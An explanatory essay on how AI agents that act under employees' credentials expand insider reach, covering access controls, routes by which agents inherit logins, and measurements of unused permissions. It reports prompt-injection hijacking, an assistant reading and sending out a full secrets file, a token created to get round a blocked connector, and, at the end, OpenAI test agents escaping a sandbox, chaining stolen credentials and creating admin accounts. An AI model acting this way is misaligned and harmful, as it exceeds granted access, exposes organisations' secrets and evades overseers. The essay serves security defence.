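# AI agents that act under employees' credentials and what they do to insider reach

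## How organisations limit what one employee can reach

In computer security, an insider is a person to whom an organisation has given access to its systems, such as an employee, contractor or administrator. Insider reach is how much of those systems one insider can read, change or destroy. Organisations keep that reach small with logins, permissions and internal barriers, most of which they designed with people in mind. Employees now hand part of their work to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, reading data and calling other systems. The agents often use the employee's own logins, keys and tokens.

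### Authentication, authorization and credentials

A system makes two separate checks before giving a person access to a file. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorization decides whether that person may have what they asked for. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) warn against treating authentication as enough to grant access, because a system can be quite sure who somebody is and still have good reason to refuse.

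*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), NIST's standard for logins to government systems, distinguishes three authentication factors: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a hardware key; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. Multi-factor authentication requires at least two different factors, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in.

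An engineer might need both her company's code repository, which stores its source code and every past version of it, and its cloud account, through which it rents servers and storage. She first goes through authentication, perhaps only once that day, by typing her password into the company's login page and touching a hardware key plugged into her laptop. Authorization follows, in which the repository's software checks each of her requests against a list of permissions. She may change her own team's code and read the code of several other teams, but she may not open the payroll system's code. The cloud account has a different list, which lets her start test servers and read their logs but not delete the customer database.

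After the engineer logs in, the site sends her browser a session cookie, a random string that the browser returns with each later request, so she doesn't have to type her password again for every page. Temoshok and colleagues prefer this to constant logins because people who have to log in repeatedly find workarounds. Her command-line tools (programs she runs by typing commands) also hold credentials, perhaps a cryptographic key for the repository, stored in a file, and an access token for the cloud account.

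An access token is a string that lets its holder do certain things for a limited time. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2020), a draft from the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, describes how a program gets and uses one. The program presents evidence that the user has agreed to its access. An authorization server checks the evidence and issues a token with a specific scope (what it allows) and duration. The program sends the token with its request to the server that holds the data, and that server validates the token and responds.

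No step in that exchange requires the user to be present. Temoshok and colleagues forbid services from treating a token alone as evidence that the user is present, and note that it may stay valid long after she has closed the application.

A credential, in the ordinary sense, is anything that proves an identity or grants access, including passwords, keys, cookies and tokens. (Temoshok and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the record that ties an identity to the means of proving it.) Many credentials work for whoever presents them. A copied cookie opens the same session as the original, unless the service uses one of the newer schemes that tie a session to a secret locked inside one device. Temoshok and colleagues wrote their guidelines to prevent theft, and they say the guidelines are not meant to stop a user who gives her secrets away, since very few technical controls can detect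 or prevent that. This exclusion covers an employee who lets an agent use her session, because nothing has been stolen and the service receives a valid credential.

### Why organisations divide access

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the classic account of why permissions should be narrow, begins with the example of an airline. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names she can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline might withhold that list from the reservation agent so that the right level of management decides how to answer a police request for it. The restriction doesn't imply that she is dishonest.

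In current terminology, the airline has defined two roles. A role is a named set of permissions that fits a job, and an administrator gives a new employee the role instead of writing out a new list. But a role has to cover whatever the job may require over months, so on any given day it allows more than the day's work needs.

Organisations can limit what an employee can reach by applying least privilege, the rule that each person or program should have only the access its work requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that it makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible. They give the military's "need-to-know" rule as an example from outside computing. They applied least privilege to programs as well as people from the start.

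While least privilege concerns one holder of access, access segmentation divides an organisation's systems and information so that one account can reach only some of them. Many organisations long did this badly, defending the outer edge of the network but letting anyone who had logged in reach a broad collection of things inside. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport where passengers, staff and crew all pass one checkpoint and are then trusted throughout the terminal. An intruder who got past the edge could move from system to system, which security engineers call lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture* recommends putting a checkpoint close to each resource and keeping the trusted area behind it as small as possible, so that access to one system never carries over automatically to the next. AI developers can go further with compartments, which are bodies of information or systems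 open only to people on an approved list.

These restrictions limit the harm that one account can do, whoever is using it. A thief who steals our engineer's credentials cannot open the payroll code, because she could not. The protection is much weaker for anything the account is allowed to reach. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still reach whatever the account is entitled to. In their example, an impostor using a human resources employee's account can open the employee database just as its owner can. Attackers will therefore look for accounts whose permissions already cover what they want.

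Organisations can also limit an insider who stays within her permissions. Software can compare each request with the account's usual pattern and block unusual ones. For the most serious actions, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend a lock that needs two keys, held by different people, so that a single deception or breach of trust is not enough to open it. They also mention that some protection lies outside the computer, in "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences". Ignorance probably protects a large company more than anyone planned, because an employee may have permission to open thousands of folders without knowing that most of them exist.

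### Accounts that belong to software

A non-human identity is an account or credential that belongs to software rather than a person. An older example, still very common, is the service account. A program that copies a database every night needs to log in to that database. The administrator who installs the program creates an account for it, with its own key and read-only permission, so that it doesn't log in as the administrator.

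Service accounts can be secure because their work is repetitive. A backup program, for example, does the same thing every night, so an administrator can list in advance the access it needs, and a request for anything else stands out.

In 2020 Rose and colleagues described two weaknesses in these limits, both involving AI and other software agents that help to run a network's defences. Their warning now looks prescient. Such an agent may need less proof of identity to log in than a person does, for instance a single API key (a fixed secret string that a program sends with its requests) where a human administrator would need two factors. An attacker who can interact with the agent might also trick it into doing something the attacker isn't permitted to do. Rose and colleagues called the question of how these agents should authenticate themselves "an open issue".

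### What an AI agent is made of

The term "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body concerned with the most advanced AI models, offers a working definition of an agent as a system that pursues a goal for a user and calls on outside tools to do it. The main parts of such a system are a model, tools and a harness. The model is a language model, which takes in and produces text. The tools are whatever the model's output can set in motion, such as a command line, a web browser or a database connection. The harness is the software that connects the model to the tools and runs the loop between them.

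Suppose the engineer asks an agent to find out why a test server keeps crashing. The harness sends the model her request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a command to fetch the server's logs. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which might then output a command to open a file in the repository. This repeats until the model produces an answer or the harness stops it. Some agents also keep a memory between tasks, and some start other agents to handle parts of the work.

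The model has no account in this example. The harness fetches the logs with the engineer's cloud token, so the cloud service applies the engineer's permissions. This is inherited access. The agent has it because it runs with her credentials, although nobody decided to grant it to the agent.

An agent of this kind fits neither of the older patterns. It is software, like the backup program, but no programmer wrote out its sequence of commands beforehand. According to the Frontier Model Forum, established identity systems such as OAuth are built on the assumption that applications behave predictably and that each request comes from one authenticated party, either a human or a fixed machine identity. Least privilege is also hard to apply to software that behaves unpredictably. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper, Booth, Fisher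 and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable" at the time of deployment, but they do not offer an answer themselves.

Some parts of an agent are also more reliable than others. The Frontier Model Forum describes the failures of models and harnesses as probabilistic and hard to predict, whereas fixed rules work well on the tools and on the environment in which the agent runs. Those rules determine how much damage a failure can do. An attack that achieves little against an agent with a few narrow tools can expose a great deal of data when used against one that can read the whole file system and the credentials stored there. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, states that an agent's privileges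 directly determine the level of risk it can introduce.

### Three ways inherited access can go wrong

The Frontier Model Forum defines an insider threat as the potential for an insider to harm an organisation's data or systems through authorized access or inside understanding, "whether intentionally or unintentionally". Including unintentional harm is important because the employee means no harm in two of the three cases below.

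A malicious employee may direct the agent to do something she knows the organisation would forbid. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file on the company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting a record that might have exposed an intrusion. In this scenario the agent has more access than the insider, who is not in the privileged IT group. With inherited access, the agent runs on the employee's own credentials and starts with only her permissions, so it can add to her power only through how it uses them.

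An outsider can hijack an honest employee's agent by putting instructions in text that the agent reads and then follows (prompt injection). The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a stranger's email with hidden instructions to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. Without a company account or a stolen password, the attacker can use an insider's access for as long as the hijack lasts, and the agent may appear to the people around it to be working normally.

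*The agent exceeds its task unprompted.* Nobody involved intends harm. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates because they require restarts. Every step may be within the agent's permissions. The fault is that the instruction didn't match what the person who gave it wanted.

These illustrations show how each failure would work, but they are not records of incidents and do not show how often each failure happens. The cases need separating because their remedies differ. Vetting staff and threatening dismissal may deter a malicious employee but will not stop a poisoned email. A filter that catches poisoned emails will not help when the harmful instruction comes from the agent's rightful user. Only a limit on the permissions themselves applies to every case. The cases are also hard to tell apart afterwards, because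 a log that records only the account and the action would show a valid credential being used for something its owner was entitled to do.

An agent that inherits an employee's access has the same permissions she does, so if an engineer cannot open the payroll code, neither can her agent. But employees' permissions have always been broader than their work required. Organisations could tolerate this partly because a person has limited time, knows about only some of what she may open, and tends to notice when she has opened something unusual. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that controls designed for human actors do not always carry over to autonomous agents. It is not yet clear whether the limits organisations set for people still hold when each person directs software that can use all of her access at once.

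## How an agent comes to hold an employee's access

The agent used a cloud token that was already on the engineer's laptop. Employees also give agents access in other ways, some of them deliberate. The method affects how long the agent keeps the access and whether anyone else can find out about it. AI developers also use such agents, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

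An agent with an employee's access usually impersonates the employee, and the receiving system cannot tell the two apart. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent acts for the employee under a credential that names both of them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) observes that agents often act indistinguishably from users and argues that delegation should replace impersonation. It is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards.

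### The terminal and the files on the laptop

An engineer often starts a coding agent from a terminal, the window where she types commands. The operating system runs the agent under her user account, like any other program she starts, so it can read the files she can read, including those where her command-line tools store their keys. The agent also receives a copy of the session's environment variables, named values that programs look up as they run, which often include passwords and API keys.

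The harness can use a credential, as it did with the engineer's cloud token, without passing it to the model. But if a command prints the token, or the agent opens the file containing it, the token becomes part of the text the harness sends to the AI provider. Bernstein's *env isolation*, a documentation page from an open-source project for running coding agents, lists other places an environment variable can end up, including the processes the agent starts, the tools it calls and log files on disk.

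How much of the employee's access the agent gets depends on the product and its settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the commands the agent runs. It is off by default. When turned on, it restricts where commands can write and which internet domains they can contact, but they can still read almost the whole computer, including credential files. Anthropic supplies no list of credentials to block, so someone has to name the files and variables to protect, or block all reading outside the project folder. An employer can impose these settings on all its developers.

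Claude Code also checks actions before they happen. In manual mode it asks the engineer before running most commands, and in auto mode, the usual default in a terminal, a separate model reviews them. Neither check limits what a command can touch once it is running. Anthropic warns that a command the engineer approves can write anywhere her user account can.

OpenAI gave its coding agent, Codex, tighter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on the employee's machine run in a sandbox with no network access and can normally write only to the project folder and temporary directories. An agent might still read a cloud key on the machine, but it couldn't use the key to contact the cloud until someone allowed the connection. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a setting that controls which environment variables the agent's commands receive, with an optional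 filter that removes variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The filter would miss a database password stored as DATABASE_URL.

The agent's access lasts as long as the credentials do. A cloud token may expire the same evening, but a key file with no expiry date works until somebody replaces it. Few people can notice that the agent has this access, because the engineer has only started a program on her own laptop. Codex can export a record of its tool calls and approvals to an employer's monitoring system, but OpenAI leaves the export off by default. The cloud provider's log will typically show her account, the time and the request, just as if she had typed the command herself.

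An agent can also pick up far more from a file than it needs. NordLayer, which sells network security software, described an example in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to get an access token for GitLab, which hosts code repositories, from a configuration file. The file also contained production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

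The assistant read the whole file in 10 separate sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an external AI service. Later, in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It reported that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them only after that.

The task required one token, but the assistant read everything stored beside it. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika blames engineers who tell assistants to fetch credentials directly, and adds that assistants can repeat the behaviour in later tasks. NordLayer found the incident with its own product, AI Scout, so it has a commercial interest in the story. TechRadar doesn't name the affected company or report that anyone misused the passwords. The case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often this happens.

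### A logged-in browser

Some agents operate a web browser, reading pages and clicking much as a person would. If the browser is the employee's own, it already holds her session cookies and sends them with the agent's requests, which lets the agent open her mail and the company wiki without handling a password. Many companies also use single sign-on, where one login gives access to dozens of applications, so the agent may be able to open some that she hasn't used for months.

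A program that connects through a service's API, the interface meant for software, normally has a scope that limits its access. The scope might let it only read an employee's calendar, for example. South points out that agents working through the visual interface bypass these controls entirely. Websites are designed for a person at the screen, so an agent using the employee's login can do whatever the employee is allowed to do there.

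An agent working in an employee's logged-in browser keeps her access until the session ends, which may be hours or weeks depending on the site. The site records her account on her usual device, and her employer is unlikely to learn that an agent is using her account unless it monitors the software on her laptop. Newer schemes that tie a session to one device don't stop the agent, because it is working on that device. If the browser runs on the AI provider's servers instead, the employee has to log in there, and the site may record an unfamiliar device and location.

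### A consent screen

An employee can use OAuth, the system of scoped tokens described earlier, to let an agent search her mail, documents or chat. She clicks a button in the agent's interface, the mail service shows her a page listing the access requested, and she accepts. In many products the AI provider keeps the resulting token on its own servers, so the agent can keep reading her mail when her laptop is off. South calls this flow the main way users grant agents access to consumer services such as email.

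An access token may expire within about an hour. Services commonly issue a refresh token with it, which the provider can exchange for new access tokens without asking the employee again, so the connection may continue for months after she has forgotten about it. Agents need some way to renew their access because, as South notes, a long task can outlast its first token. The difficulty is renewing the token without leaving the agent more access than its work requires.

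Consent leaves a better record than the other routes. The service stores the employee's decision and usually shows it to her in a list of connected applications. In many business products, an administrator can also see the connection or block the application in advance. The service can log which application sent a request, so the agent only partly impersonates the employee. An investigator could separate the messages that the agent's application opened from those the employee opened in her browser. It would be harder to tell whether she had asked the agent for a particular message or the agent had fetched it on its own.

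South traces part of this difficulty to how people instruct agents. In ordinary software, clicking a button or filling in a form gives a clear, recordable sign of what the user wants. An agent may instead receive a forwarded email thread and a vague request, and have to work out from them what the user has authorized.

The application's name isn't always informative either. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard that originally had no authentication but now uses OAuth. South warns that one registration method lets any program sign itself up and obtain credentials, which produces large numbers of anonymous clients. MCP also hasn't fully standardized how the intermediate server logs in to the service behind it, such as GitHub or Salesforce. Developers often build that step themselves, and the service may record only the credential they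 chose.

### A personal token

Many services let users generate a personal access token on a settings page, originally for use in their own scripts. An employee who copies her token into an agent's configuration lets the agent use the service in her name. According to GitLab, anyone holding one of its personal tokens can act as the user who created it, and most of these tokens allow reading and writing in all repositories. GitLab's staff handbook page *gitleaks on your laptop* warns that a single leaked token can affect every repository and project the account can access.

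A personal token keeps working after its creator logs out, often until an expiry date she chose. The service lists it on her settings page under whatever name she typed, and an administrator may also be able to see that it exists. Neither can tell from the list which program is using it. The service's log shows requests from her account, perhaps with a note that they came through a token. That note would distinguish them from her browsing but not from requests made by a script she wrote.

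NordLayer's other incident involved a token like this. An employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, the company's internal documentation platform, but the official MCP connection appeared to prevent it. The employee asked whether creating an API token would provide access instead, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. TechRadar presents this as an agent bypassing corporate restrictions, which seems a little misleading because the employee proposed the workaround.

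The company had restricted one connection but left the employee's account unchanged. The new token presumably carried the employee's existing right to read those pages. TechRadar suggests that the employee may only have wanted convenience, and recommends that companies offer approved routes instead of relying on restrictions alone. This recommendation seems sensible, because an employee who can create tokens can open a new route each time the security team closes one.

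### A login typed in directly

An employee can also type her username and password, or paste a key, into her conversation with the agent. The agent then has the secret, and copies may remain on the AI provider's servers and in saved transcripts. The secret works until someone changes it. If the service requires a second factor, she may have to approve the login on her phone, and the agent then has its own session. The service records a successful login by her, and usually nobody else knows that the agent made it.

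Secrets given to an agent can also remain accessible after the conversation ends. Coding agents read an instruction file at the start of every session, and the security company Radware searched such files for working keys. According to Radware's *The New .env*, in more than eight out of ten cases a person had typed the key in to get the tool running and forgotten to remove it.

A developer may save a secret in Claude Code by accident. When they approve a command by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code stores the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. Apiiro, another security company, searched GitHub for public copies of this file. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, it found 104,185 copies, which exposed 2,539 secrets across 1,994 repositories. One of the secrets was the owner password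 for a medical-records database.

The affected repositories are about 2% of those where Apiiro found the file. This share doesn't measure how many employees give secrets to agents, because Apiiro could count only public files and most of the repositories belonged to individual developers. Like Radware, Apiiro sells protection against the problem it measured.

In a disputed case from October 2026, an Accenture contractor allegedly connected a personal Claude Code account to a US Defense Department system. Vittoria Elliott reported this in *Wired* on 29 October, citing unnamed sources. *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) relays the allegations for the technology site TNW, which did not verify them independently.

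The sources allege that the contractor gave the agent login credentials so it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave the agent administrative access and a way around the normal login controls. It reportedly ran for two months on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's internet-connected network for unclassified information, in a system that several intelligence agencies use. The agent also appears to have sent credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The Defense Department had banned its staff from using Claude, according to TechRadar's *'It's 100 percent a national security threat'*.

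An Accenture spokesperson said that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that the company had fully met its legal and contractual obligations. The company did not identify the investigators. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) reports that Accenture also did not say whether it denied that the connection and the data transfer had happened. The Defense Department declined to comment on the status of its networks.

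Some of the coverage goes beyond the evidence. TechRadar describes the credential leak as confirmed, whereas Constantin and IBTimes UK write that the agent "appears" to have sent the data. NIST had flagged the website as high-risk because a flaw there could let attackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case. The sources say that Accenture should have reported the incident within 72 hours, but it isn't publicly established that the reporting rule applied.

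The allegation therefore can't be treated as an established incident, but what it describes would require no unusual technique. A valid administrator login would work for an agent much as it does for the contractor who owns it, and the system would probably record the agent's work under the contractor's name.

### Why impersonation is the default

An employee can usually set up any of these arrangements in a few minutes, using access she already has. She doesn't need a new account, and she rarely needs an administrator unless the company controls which applications its staff may connect. The agent is doing part of her job, so her permissions usually cover what it needs.

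Giving an agent its own identity takes more effort than letting it use an employee's. Someone with authority over each system has to create the account, decide what it may do and take responsibility for it. Tokens that name both the user and the agent would avoid some of this work, but only with services that can interpret them. Within a single company, missing technology is probably not the main obstacle. South thinks OAuth already works well when an agent uses internal tools while the user is present, and expects more trouble when agents cross between organisations or work unattended. Impersonation therefore seems to persist for many everyday tasks mostly because it is easier.

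Some products keep credentials away from the agent. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex removes the secrets configured for it before the agent starts work. In the cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts, the employee's GitHub credential never enters the machine where the agent runs. A proxy outside that machine acts as a credential broker. It attaches the credential to the agent's requests and rejects a few kinds of change, such as deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a repository). But GitHub still lets the agent update any branch that the employee's connected access and the repository's rules allow. A hijacked agent could not copy the employee's credential, but it could still change code she has permission to change.

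## Why the same permissions reach further in an agent's hands

An agent that runs on an employee's credentials starts with the same permissions she has, but in practice it can reach far more than she ever does, and sometimes more than anyone meant her to have.

### Permitted, used and onward reach

Permitted reach is everything a set of credentials allows its holder to access. Used reach is the part the holder actually accesses in the course of work. Onward reach is whatever else the holder could access by using other credentials found within the permitted reach.

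The engineer from the earlier examples is allowed to read several other teams' code, which is her permitted reach in the repository. In a normal month she opens a small fraction of it, which is her used reach. Suppose a project she has never opened contains an old test script with a database password in it. The people who run the database never gave her access, but anyone who reads the script can log in, so the database is part of her onward reach.

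Onward reach can extend several steps, because the database might contain a key to a storage account, which might contain more keys. Finding its full extent would mean listing everything the engineer's own credentials open, adding everything that the credentials stored there open, and repeating until nothing new appears. An administrator who reviews the engineer's permissions normally sees only the first list.

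In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose agents whose permissions grow and shrink with the task. They define an agent's effective authority as every operation on every resource that it can bring about, whether directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. They admit that this is hard to calculate. Credential issuers can add up what they have issued, but tools may hold credentials of their own, and servers may keep old tokens.

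The paper's running example shows how far an agent's permitted reach can exceed the reach it uses, even when no stray password is involved. A coding assistant connects to GitHub with an older, broad type of personal access token. The token gives it roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, on every repository the user can access. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user has 50 repositories, as in the paper's later worked example, the agent has about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository available for a task that needs two.

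### How much access accounts leave unused

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures to show that organisations rarely achieve least privilege: accounts in one company's cloud analysis used only 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Both figures come from real measurements, but each covers something narrower than this summary suggests.

The 1% is the share of granted permissions that cloud accounts used, according to Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which drew on more than 500 risk assessments. The figure covers both human and software accounts, but it mostly describes software, which had ten times as many accounts. Over 60% of the accounts had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. If the 1% is an average that includes those idle accounts, the active ones would have used about 2.5%.

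More than half the accounts were what Microsoft calls super admins, which have every permission on every resource. The big cloud platforms offer over 40,000 permissions between them, and even a very busy administrator would leave nearly all of them unused. The total also seems to count kinds of action, not amounts of data. An employee might use a single storage-read permission to open one file or a million, so "1% of permissions used" doesn't mean 99% of the data went unread.

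A year later, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put the share of permissions used at 2%, based on 209 million accounts. Software accounts used 3%, and Microsoft notes that people used a slightly smaller share than software did. That comparison matters more here than the overall figure because agents inherit people's permissions.

Other security companies have also found that accounts use few of their permissions. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* reports that Permiso estimated use at 5.3% across users and roles, and that in an older CloudKnox survey at least nine in ten accounts used no more than 2% to 5%. Palo Alto Networks examined more than 680,000 accounts at over 200 organisations and found that 99% had excessive permissions that went unused. Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything*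 (2026) gives the same percentage and number of accounts, so its figure is probably the old result. All these companies sell products for managing access or cloud security, and Microsoft used its own product for its measurement. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but none of them found accounts using anything close to all the permissions they had.

A GitHub workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically when something happens in a repository, for instance to test a proposed change. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 public repositories. At the time, a workflow could read and change its repository by default, unless the developer restricted it with a line in the workflow file. About 900 of the files (0.2%) had that line, and the other 99.8% kept the default.

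Koishybayev and colleagues measured how many developers had changed a setting, not which permissions the workflows used. Developers had also had little time to change it, because GitHub (2021) announced the setting in April of that year and the researchers found their repositories through activity that ended in July. They chose repositories where GitHub's own automation account had been active, which probably favoured workflows that needed write access.

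GitHub (2023) has since made read-only access the default for new organisations but left existing ones unchanged. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows still declared no permissions. It treated all of these as having write access, though some presumably had only the read-only default.

Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025), in *Granite*, came closer to measuring excess permissions. A workflow consists of jobs, each job consists of steps, and every step holds all of its job's permissions even if only one step needs them. They estimated that 46.3% of 12,915 jobs in popular repositories gave at least one step more permissions than it needed. They then ran 39 jobs and recorded what each step did. In 38 of them, at least one step left a permission unused. That number fell to 14 when they ignored permissions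 to read things that were already public. In a further set of 42 over-privileged jobs, on average about six steps per job held write access and one needed it.

These findings support the general claim that organisations grant much more access than people or programs use, even where narrowing it takes one line in a file. None of them measures what an engineer at an AI developer can open.

### The limits that came with people

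Parkinson and colleagues argue that excess access persists because the people who hold it use so little of it. An organisation can give 300 engineers read access to nearly all its code and see no harm for years, because the engineers are slow, forgetful and limited in what they know how to do. These limits have worked as an access control, though no policy mentions them and no auditor tests them. Their effect is also very hard to measure, since there is no record of the harm avoided when nobody thinks to open a file.

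The most obvious of these limits is speed. An engineer who opens an unfamiliar repository needs a few minutes to work out what it contains. An agent can read the same files in seconds, and it reads each one in full, where the engineer would have skimmed to the function she wanted.

An employee's permissions have also always covered the code, the cloud logs and the company wiki, but on her own she could search only one of them at a time. She can now start several agents and have them search all three at once.

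Employees also reach less than their permissions allow because they often don't know where to look. They find things largely by remembering them or asking a colleague, while an agent can list every folder the account may open and search by content. Companies have had internal search engines for years, so this limit was already weakening, but an employee usually reads only a few of the results. An agent can read them all, notice the name of another system, and search for that.

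People also often stop when they are blocked. An engineer whose command fails with "access denied" often puts the task off or asks a colleague, who may tell her she shouldn't be in that system. An agent may try another way, and can keep trying for as long as the harness lets it run.

Limited skill has also kept employees from using some of their permissions. An analyst might have permission to query a cloud system whose command language she never learned. An agent that knows the language lets her use that permission.

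It is less clear whether agents show the restraint that people do. A person who stumbles on a colleague's salary usually closes the file and would feel odd about opening the next one. Language models sometimes show similar caution, but not reliably. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which an agent could finish its task with a less powerful tool. Six of the 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The other five did better, so this weakness probably depends a good deal on the model and its training.

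The formal controls remain, but the agent removes the informal limits that made it tolerable to draw the formal ones so loosely.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an employee's account has permission to read 400 repositories, 12 of which each contain one stored credential (these numbers are invented). Someone who reads a steady r repositories per hour will, after t hours, have seen min(N, r × t) of the N repositories open to them. This is the smaller of the number available and the number they have had time to read. On average, 3% of the repositories seen will contain a credential.

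If an employee has access to 400 repositories containing 12 credentials in total, a person reading 20 repositories an hour will get through 80 in four hours and find an average of 80 × 12/400 = 2.4 credentials. An agent reading 2,000 an hour will get through all 400 in 12 minutes and find all 12 credentials. If a setting limits the agent's session to 40 repositories, it will finish them in 72 seconds and find an average of 1.2 credentials.

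| Reader | Repositories open | Seen in four hours | Expected credentials | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 20 an hour | 400 | 80 | 2.4 | 93% |
| Agent, 2,000 an hour | 400 | 400 | 12 | 100% |
| Agent, 2,000 an hour | 40 | 40 | 1.2 | 72% |

The agent reads a hundred times faster than the person but comes across only five times as many credentials, because it runs out of repositories. Beyond 12 minutes, making it faster changes nothing, and only N matters. This is why the confined agent is expected to come across half as many credentials as the slower human with unrestricted access. Confining the agent cuts the expected number of credentials by 90%, from 12 to 1.2, but it still has a 72% chance of coming across at least one (last column), and one may be enough if it opens something important.

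The person in the table is also unusually diligent, since hardly anyone spends four hours reading 80 repositories unrelated to their job. Most of the protection came from employees having no reason to look at those repositories. An engineer who opens only the five she works on would expect to find 0.15 credentials, and the agent would expect to find 80 times as many.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

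- The credentials lie at random among the repositories, and the 40 in the confined session are a random selection too. In reality credentials cluster in code that manages infrastructure. If the task concerns infrastructure, the 40 could contain most of the 12.
- Neither reader is hunting for credentials. A person who was would go straight to the likely places and do much better than 2.4.
- Anyone who opens a repository sees the credential in it. This probably flatters the person, who would miss some.
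- Both work at a constant rate, and no alarm or rate limit stops the agent.
- Meeting a credential is all that counts. The example doesn't cover whether the credential still works or whether anyone tries it.

The figure of 12 in 400 may be too low. Microsoft found exposed secrets, such as passwords and keys, in 23% of the code repositories it analysed in 2023. At that rate, 92 of the 400 would contain at least one. The agent would find secrets in all 92, the person in about 18, and the confined agent in about nine.

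### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI followed a chain of credentials through the company's systems, and OpenAI later published counts from the incident. They were evaluation agents rather than staff assistants, and no employee had lent them a login. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had deliberately turned off some of its products' safeguards and ran the agents in a sandbox that should have kept them away from the internet and the company's infrastructure.

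The agents escaped the sandbox by exploiting software flaws. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's later technical report, they read 956 secrets in the company's cloud credential store, including master keys for an internal software repository and credentials belonging to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. They also gained administrator access to a cluster of machines in its cloud and obtained tokens for the service that controls permissions there. Nobody had granted the agents any of this access, and they gained much of it by using one credential to reach the next.

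It happened quickly. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. According to the company's timeline, the 956 secrets were read at 14:43, and responders began shutting down the tests at 17:37. Five and a half hours is not especially slow for an alert with no obvious cause, and a human intruder might well have spent that time working out what the first few credentials were for. Earlier in the month, agents from the same tests had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, where they went from running code on a single machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

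The agents also shared what they found. They had turned the internal software repository into a message board, and on 10 July one of them posted 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users there for others to pick up. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the repository. What a human insider learns usually stays with her, but these agents could build on access gained by others they had never dealt with. When OpenAI cleaned up on 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages.

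Persistence seems to have been a large part of the cause. A person given an impossible task would have complained to whoever set it, but the agents kept trying. No OpenAI model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test set, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks are 22% of the set, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer it let them work.

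It is unclear how much of this applies to an employee's coding assistant. Breaking out required skill at attacking software, which the tests were designed to elicit. The main model was also a research prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that models were over a hundred times less likely to attack the infrastructure around a test when it ran them with the instructions and harness from its products. OpenAI was measuring its own safeguards, but even a much smaller effect would make the incident a poor guide to how often an ordinary assistant would behave this way.

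At one of the world's leading AI developers, the secrets store was a few steps away from a machine that should have had no access to it. That case is a better guide to how far an agent can follow a chain of stored keys than to how likely an agent is to try. An employee's agent has less reason to follow the chain, but it starts in a better position because it is already inside the company with a valid login and doesn't have to break out of a sandbox to reach the first stored key.

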